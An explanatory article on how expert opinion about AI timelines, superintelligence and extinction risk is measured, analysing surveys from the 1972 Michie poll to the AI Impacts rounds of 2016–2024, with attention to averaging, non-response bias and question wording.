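# How expert consensus forms on superintelligence, AI timelines and long-term AI risk

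## What expert consensus means when the event has not happened

Expert consensus is wide agreement among the people who know a subject best. Governments, courts and newspapers rely on it where outsiders cannot judge the evidence themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, writes consensus statements for this reason. Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to find out whether experts also agree on when artificial intelligence (AI) will outperform people and whether the result could be a catastrophe. They have used polls, forecasting panels, structured debates, signed statements and international reports.

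AI experts are judging a future event with no precedent, whereas climate scientists mostly agree about warming that has already been measured. This makes AI experts' statements easy to misread. In September 2026 CBS News reported the views of several of them in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark of MIT put the chance of losing control of AI in the next few decades "way above 50%" if companies race without restraint. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. A person could accept all three statements, because Hubinger was talking about everyone's death within ten years, Tegmark about loss of control over a longer period and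 under a specific condition, and Mitchell about present systems.

### Four kinds of agreement

Experts may agree that a claim is true. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2007), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on "global climate change" and found none with evidence against the claim that humans are contributing to it. She distinguished this from the question of how fast the climate will change, which the same scientists were still debating.

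Experts may also agree on a probability, meaning that their individual estimates are close together. An average doesn't show this, because widely spread estimates also have an average.

Experts can agree that a risk deserves priority, which is a judgment about attention and money, without agreeing on a measure to address it, such as a research programme, a licence or a ban. Oreskes says explicitly that climate science identifies a problem without settling the policy.

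Suppose five researchers put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century at 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80%. All five want governments to spend more on preventing it, because each thinks that even a 1% chance of so large a loss justifies the cost. They disagree about what else to do, with the researcher at 1% favoring university grants and the one at 80% wanting to halt development. A journalist could accurately report that the five agree AI risk is serious, but not that they agree catastrophe is likely.

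In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found that 48% of the machine learning researchers who answered wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, although the median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5%.

### The terms, and why they are not interchangeable

- *Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers usually report the year by which the chance is 50%, so a timeline of 2045 means even odds by 2045.
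- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues use it, exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost.
- *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Each study sets its own definition, and a date for AGI means little without it.
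- *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. CBS News took nearly the same wording from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt its development.
- *Extinction or disempowerment* covers human extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People could survive the second.

Even surveys that use the same term can define it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term HLMI for a system that matches or beats a "typical human" in most professions. Grace and colleagues kept the term but required the system to handle every task, and at lower cost than human workers. Other things being equal, their HLMI should arrive later.

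Readers also can't deduce one answer from another. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecasts reached 50% after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for full automation of labor, though the two milestones sound similar. Both terms describe what machines could do, not when employers will have replaced workers with them.

Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires a further judgment about what happens once HLMI exists. Someone might give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 10% chance that HLMI, once built, leads to extinction. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2050 and leads to extinction is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A journalist who reports the 10% without the condition doubles the estimate. Müller and Bostrom's question about superintelligence was also conditional. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked how likely superintelligence was within 2 and within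 30 years of it, so an answer of "75% within 30 years" doesn't give a calendar date.

### Median, mean and spread

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. For the five invented researchers, it is 10%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 136 divided by 5, or about 27%. Both figures are correct, even though the mean is nearly three times the median.

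With dates, the gap between the median and the mean can be much larger, because answers can fall centuries in the future but not in the past. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2133. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and their answers for a 50% chance of HLMI had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. An answer of "never" has no year to average, so a researcher calculating the mean has to leave it out or invent a number.

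Spread is how far apart different experts' answers are, which is separate from how uncertain each expert is. One expert might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, which is a wide range. If a hundred experts all gave those same probabilities, there would be no spread between them, but each would still be very unsure of the date.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

People agree for many reasons. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller treats a consensus as a fact that needs explaining. An outsider may infer that the agreed view is probably right when shared knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement.

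One rival explanation for agreement is luck, as when someone reads the correct time off a broken watch. Another is a shared error. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. The bacterial explanation was correct, but an eminent author's paper, the accepted physiology of the stomach and the interests of drug companies all counted against it. The last rival explanation is convenience. In a 1956 report on atomic radiation, leading American geneticists concealed serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject.

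Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions are met, each of them a matter of degree. The people who agree must mean the same thing by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence. Varied lines of evidence must appear to support their view. The group must also be socially diverse. To illustrate the last condition, he imagines a consensus, backed by several kinds of study, that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. If it emerged that tobacco companies had helped to fund all the studies, nobody should still trust the consensus, even though the evidence would be as varied as before.

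Philosophers dispute parts of this. In a later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports Stegenga's view that rigorous methods for weighing evidence can suffice without social diversity, and that too much diversity hinders them. Oreskes bases her case mainly on whether the theory itself has broad observational support, has made predictions that came true, has survived attempts to refute it, draws on independent kinds of evidence and explains the facts well. Miller objects that the consensus then carries no weight of its own, since a minority view with better evidence would still be more credible. That seems logically right, but it is less helpful to laypeople, who usually cannot assess the evidence but can at least find out who agrees and who paid them.

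Independent evidence is the hardest condition to meet for an unprecedented event. For climate change, Oreskes can point to thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and coral reefs, as well as successful predictions. In 1980 the climatologist Suki Manabe predicted that warming would be strongest near the poles, and an Arctic assessment confirmed this in 2004. No one has observed a superintelligence, but trends in computing hardware, performance on particular tasks and the automation of work are evidence about the pace of progress. Using these trends to estimate a date for HLMI requires a judgment about how long they will continue, and forecasting extinction requires several more judgments. Experts also look at the same graphs and read one another's forecasts, which makes their judgments less independent. Miller discusses the extreme case of a group that blindly follows a guru, where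 the members' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Expert forecasts are also hard to test. Oreskes concedes that a climate model's long-range forecast can't be checked until the answer is of little use, so modellers test their models against past temperatures. Forecasters of human extinction have no past cases to test against. A probability is even harder to check, because someone who said 10% can claim to have been reasonable whether or not the event occurs. Checking such forecasts requires a long series of them, to see whether about one in ten came true.

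As for shared standards, an opinion poll is the textbook case of what the philosopher Steve Fuller calls an accidental consensus. Each person reaches the same answer alone and for private reasons, and nobody checks that they all understood the question the same way. Miller accepts that such agreement cannot count as shared knowledge. Two experts who both answer "2045" may have different machines in mind, and one expert wrote to Müller and Bostrom about being unable to say what a "typical human" is.

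On Miller's account, a group reaches consensus when its members jointly accept a claim as the group's position, which some may do without believing it. A survey adds up individual beliefs, so it does not measure consensus in this sense. A signed statement or an assessment report comes closer to joint acceptance, but the 1956 radiation report shows that individual opinions can be lost when a group settles on a joint position.

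Social diversity is easier to arrange because an organiser can invite people from different countries, disciplines and employers, though these people may not agree.

All this is a reason to treat forecasts as estimates and to give more credit to agreement about what AI systems do today, which people can test. It does not make the estimates worthless. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that political experts in a long-running study predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but argue that long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and that pooled forecasts tend to beat those of a randomly chosen individual.

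### Who could count as an expert

In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, Oreskes compares scientists with plumbers. People trust a plumber because she has the training, and they check her references first. On the future of AI, the people with technical training are not the ones with a track record in forecasting.

People who build AI know best what current systems can do and where they fail. But building AI doesn't train them to predict the field decades ahead, let alone its effects on politics or war, and some of them have a financial stake in the answer. People who study AI's risks have spent the most time on how things might go wrong. Many probably chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, so their agreement partly reflects who joined the field. Superforecasters have the kind of track record Oreskes would ask for, because they have made unusually accurate predictions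 on questions that have since been settled. But most such questions are settled within months or a few years, and nobody yet knows how far the skill extends to events decades away.

### The first polls

In June 1972 ten men, most of them computer scientists, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organised the meeting. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), which draws on archives of the meeting, reports that Michie gave participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Michie asked when machines would approximate adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field,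 said it was "too early to speculate". Powell finds such claims disingenuous, given how freely the group speculated.

Michie then sent the questionnaire to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. He published the results in *Nature* the following February, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Almost nobody expected human-level machines within ten years. *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts' summary, describes the rest as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Müller and Bostrom reprint the figures as percentages (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25), but these add up to 62, so they are more likely head-counts. If so, seventeen people chose twenty years, and no such machine existed when that period ended in 1992. About half of those who replied called the risk of takeover "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial" and a few called it "overwhelming".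 Michie wrote that an objective basis for prediction was lacking and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

The next poll in Müller and Bostrom's review of earlier work was taken in 2006, when the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary AI conference at Dartmouth College handed out wireless voting devices. Of 123 votes on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% were for "more than 50 years" and another 41% for "never". The audience also voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 14% of those 110 votes were for "never".

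More systematic polls followed, but their samples were small. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 participants at a conference on AGI, on paper and without anonymity. The dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test by seeming human in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Two years later Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 anonymous answers at a conference in Oxford, a response rate of 41%, and got a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. The two groups overlapped considerably. Both differed from the Dartmouth audience because people who attend a conference on AGI mostly think it worth attempting. Sandberg and Bostrom had asked each person for the dates by which the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%, and Müller and Bostrom adopted that format for their larger poll.

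## Large surveys of published AI researchers

Most early polls reached people who had chosen to attend a conference on human-level AI. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed the broader group of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, whether or not they are interested in the distant future. It ran this Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, so readers can compare the answers over time.

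### How the survey works

The team starts by choosing publication venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the machine learning conference ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Most of the venues are conferences because machine learning researchers publish most of their work there. Researchers need only a recent paper at one of these venues to qualify, so the team doesn't have to judge who is an expert.

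The team then looks for the authors' email addresses. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), her reply to critics of the survey's methods, that the team wrote individually to about 20,000 people in 2023. An open link shared among colleagues would probably have drawn more people who already cared about the subject. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. To attract people without strong opinions, the team also announced the survey in advance, sent several reminders and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

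Grace and colleagues developed the 2016 questions by interviewing machine learning researchers. To find confusing wording, the team also had test respondents take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant.

The survey team gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short and still covers many topics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, for example, each person estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and each task received around 250 estimates.

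The team also randomly assigns respondents different versions of the same question. In 2023, one group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and a third group estimated the probability that it would happen within 100 years. Because assignment is random, the groups should hold similar opinions on average, so any large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

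Cleaning the data can remove many replies. In the 2024 round, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Finally, the team fits a curve to each person's dates and probabilities and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls.

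### Results of the four rounds

| Fieldwork | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (10% on one version) |
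| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 after cleaning | 10% | 2042 | 10% (general question) |

The 10% response rate for 2024 counts all 2,052 replies. The 1,580 people in the analysis are only 8% of those invited, but many invitations presumably also went to people who weren't authors, so the response rate among real authors was probably closer to 10%.

AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' own 2023 round had more respondents, at 2,778.

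The two dates for 2022, 2059 and 2060, come from the same forecast. AI Impacts' first report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, which is 2059 counting from 2022. Grace and colleagues also give 37 years but print the date as 2060, probably because of rounding, since people answered in the middle of the year. The drop from 2022 to 2023 is therefore 12 or 13 years, and the choice between them doesn't affect any conclusion.

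From 2016 to 2024, the expected date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, but eight of those 27 years reflect the passage of time. Reports that cite the drop in waiting time therefore overstate how much opinion changed.

Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The forecast date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues found that the drop was statistically significant among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.0001). The four added venues don't seem to explain it either, because their authors' opinions were similar to those of NeurIPS and ICML authors.

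Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, respondents brought 21 forward and pushed 11 back, and the average change was one year. This is partly because respondents expected most tasks within about ten years, which left less room for the dates to move. But of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecasts in 2023. The 2023 respondents expected general human-level AI sooner than the 2016 respondents had, but expected many individual tasks later, which is a reason to be careful with the headline date.

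The confidence band was narrower in 2023 because the larger sample made the average more precise, not because respondents had come closer together. Individual forecasts remained far apart. The pooled forecast that year gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

In the first three rounds, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with undergraduate degrees from North America. The dates also depend heavily on which milestone respondents are asked about. Portfolio reported that respondents in 2024 put full automation of labor at 2098, 56 years after HLMI.

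The team also asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions soon after HLMI, which comes close to asking about superintelligence. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Respondents also assessed an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and so speed up their own improvement, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

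### The rise from 5% to 10%

The median probability of extinction or disempowerment on the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion may have shifted less than the median did. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, across the three versions of the question combined. If a few more had answered 5%, the median would have fallen below 10%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

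The mean on the general question in 2024 was 18.3%, well above the median. Across all versions, about a quarter of respondents put the probability at 25% or more.

Many respondents who leaned towards optimism or pessimism still gave some probability to the opposite extreme. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

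### What respondents agree on, and where they split

Respondents in 2024 agreed most clearly on the need for more AI safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it. In 2016, 48% wanted it to have higher priority.

Respondents disagreed on how fast AI should advance. The team asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. A politician can cite this survey to support funding safety research, but can claim the backing of only about a third of respondents for either slowing development down or speeding it up.

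Respondents were more often worried about harms other than extinction. 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control and about inequality. 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers are consistent with a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, because a person can consider a disaster possible and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

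### Do worried researchers answer more often?

The most common objection to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is possible non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, and they may not have opened the survey. With a 15% response rate, their absence could distort the results.

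AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal. Hamilton (2003) analysed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, but lower rates for specialised groups and for long invitation lists. The expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

A normal response rate shows that the team did not run the survey badly, but the answers could still be heavily biased. Suppose 38% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and none of the 85% who ignored the invitation would have. The true share among everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%. Nobody thinks the nonrespondents are that uniform, but the response rate can't rule it out. Showing that the answers are representative requires other evidence about who responded.

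AI Impacts is right to reject some critics' claim that most respondents skipped the extinction questions or dropped out on reaching them. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the version about the next 100 years, because the team gave the others a different version. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if those who dropped out had been the least worried of all, the median estimate would still have been 5%.

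Who chose to start the survey could also bias the results. Grace acknowledges that members of the AI safety community, whose work is to reduce extreme risks from AI, are probably more likely to take part. A few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But the community is small. When the team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest.

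In 2022 Grace also sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI. Under each logo, 8% or 9% of recipients responded before reminders were sent. She does not present this as a careful experiment because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

The best check on whether enthusiasts skewed the results is to look only at respondents who had barely thought about the subject. AI Impacts did this for people who said they had given it "very little" thought, meaning they couldn't remember thinking about it, or "a little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These people are unlikely to have filled in a survey because they were worried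 about AI, so their answers are good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median.

People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who had hardly thought about them. If thinking about the subject makes so little difference, the 5% figure may reflect a general impression, or a habit of choosing small round numbers, more than specialist knowledge.

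The check also does not cover people who decline because they dislike the topic. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) that he read the questions and declined because many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined why they did so, and only twelve replied. Two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. From these few replies, AI Impacts suggests that objectors might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace doubts the figure is that high.

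If a tenth of the 85% who did not respond were boycotting the survey and would all have answered zero, and the rest would have answered like the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile in 2023 was still 5%. A boycott of that size would therefore lower the mean but not the median. A much larger boycott would lower the median too.

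The team also looked up details about people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower participation would make the survey's timelines slightly shorter and its risk estimates slightly higher.

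These checks make it unlikely that the 2023 median resulted from worried researchers being more likely to respond. They are weaker evidence about the 2024 round, which had a lower response rate and a higher median.

### Funders and the choice of questions

Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. Some researchers suspected that these links had influenced the survey questions.

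AI Impacts responds that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money it raised for the survey was for paying respondents, and Grace argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it.

This is a fair answer to the charge of manipulating the results, and the results support it. Respondents worried more about misinformation than about runaway AI, split evenly on slowing AI development, and expected full automation of labor to be far in the future. AI Impacts has also released a reanalysis of the 2023 data with its code. But funders can have an effect without influencing any answers, by deciding which subjects researchers study, as in Miller's example of tobacco companies paying for studies of passive smoking. The funders' interests may help explain why a survey of thousands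 of people has several questions about extinction. Grace told Scientific American that the subject deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

Dietterich complains more specifically that some of the questions require people to assume that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. The questions about what follows HLMI do require this assumption, but the three versions of the extinction question use the phrases "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and don't require anyone to assume that HLMI will be built. Those versions also produced medians of 5% or 10%.

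Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. One version names human inability to control advanced AI as the cause but gives no further detail. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. Some wrote in the comments about outcomes other than extinction, and the team can't separate answers about literal extinction from those about a permanent loss of human power. Headlines about the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" therefore go beyond what respondents answered.

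Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey's list of venues leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Her criticism is valid, because the survey covers people who publish at technical venues, and their views may differ from those of researchers who study AI's effects on society. Mitchell also ignored her own invitation to take part, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suspects that busy senior people do this more often, which would skew the sample towards junior researchers.

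### Guesses without a model

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully. The survey team doesn't ask them to justify their predictions, and he would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail.

AI Impacts largely concedes this. Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates and says the right response is often a more thorough study of the problem. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

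The first reason is stronger, because a survey is the right way to find out what researchers believe and doesn't need a risk model to do so. The second depends on whether researchers' guesses are reliable, which the survey can't establish. The survey's figures are best read as a measure of concern within the profession, and Dietterich is right that they are poor evidence about the size of the danger.

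Another objection is that respondents unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant tiny numbers.

### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now publish less at the surveyed venues. Portfolio reported the survey team's view that this probably leaves their researchers underrepresented. The gap is serious because those researchers see new systems months before anyone else. Their employers also profit from high expectations, so including more of these researchers would add knowledge but also a conflict of interest. Their underrepresentation may make the survey's dates later.

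Another selection effect works in the opposite direction. People who think AI is a dead end rarely make a career of it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out.

The 2042 date comes from the newest answers, which published researchers gave in December 2024, before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 came out. Forecasts moved by more than a decade in the sixteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and they may have moved as much again since December 2024.

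The news site Cybernews conducted a more recent but much weaker poll in early October 2026. It questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, while just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition is less demanding than HLMI, so the dates aren't comparable with those in the ESPAI. Almost four in ten wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, against 34% who preferred a slower pace in the ESPAI. With so few respondents, even a random sample could be off by nine percentage points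 either way, more than the difference between the two results.

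## How question wording and averaging change the result

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked one sample of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything, and got two answers, 2047 and 2116. The survey team had assigned the researchers at random to differently worded questions, so the gap came from the wording and not from what either group knew. The same five estimates of a risk can also give a group figure of 4%, 5% or 17%, depending on how they are averaged.

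### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). Both questions are about when unaided machines could work better and more cheaply than people, but HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. The team told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

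| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Taken literally, the definitions imply that full automation of labor should arrive no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to patients. Once machines do every task better and more cheaply, a hospital would not need a person for any part of the job. Full automation could arrive earlier than HLMI, because HLMI also covers tasks that belong to no occupation.

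Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data lists the answers before any processing. The answers to the two questions already differ widely at that stage, so the statistics don't cause the gap. Half the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three dates.

| What respondents estimated (2023) | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
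|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for full automation to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. This misreads the question, which is about whether machines "could be built" and includes an explicit instruction to ignore adoption. Some respondents may have misread it the same way, since "automation of labor" suggests people losing their jobs. But the HLMI question includes the same instruction, so this explanation works only if respondents followed it there and overlooked it in the question about full automation.

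Grace and colleagues point out another difference. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In the raw answers, the median chance within twenty years was 30% for the HLMI respondents and 2% for the others. If disruption alone explained that difference, respondents would have to think it more than 90% likely that some disaster would stop progress by then.

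The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the later FAOL date. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about full automation, while the HLMI respondents may have been picturing tasks from their own work. If so, the later date reflects more careful thought about what "all" includes. The survey team could check this by giving a random group the FAOL question without the earlier questions.

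People also may not see an occupation as the sum of its tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. To the extent that both questions describe the same event, they call the gap a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked.

The FAOL forecast has also been less stable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI forecast barely moved. The FAOL forecast then moved 48 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

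### Naming a year or naming a probability

The table of raw answers contains a second inconsistency. Respondents asked to name a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for the probability at 20 years typically said 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. Both groups were random samples of the same respondents.

Grace and colleagues asked some people to name years and others to give probabilities. After curve fitting and averaging, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. The published figure of 24 years, or 2047, combines the two groups. If the survey had used only one form of the question, its headline date would have been about 2040 or 2057.

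The effect also appears for narrower milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of forecasts about retail sales jobs, respondents asked for the probability of automation by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

This may be because each form makes a different kind of caution easy. A doubtful respondent who is given a date can answer 5%. If asked when the chance will reach 90%, the same respondent has to name a year, and may feel silly naming one several centuries away. Neither form is clearly neutral.

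Respondents gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities by fixed years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Because this bias is consistent, it distorts comparisons between surveys less than it distorts any single date. Even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so opinion really did shift toward earlier dates.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines without asking for a forecast. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it, then projected the rest at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for full automation. However, reaching human level in one research area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

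### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

In 2023 every respondent answered a general question about the long-run effects of HLMI and one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment.

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
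| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Adding a time limit to the question lowered the share of worried answers, as it should, but specifying a cause did not. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI was twice the median for all AI causes together. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those causes and can't be more probable than all of them combined.

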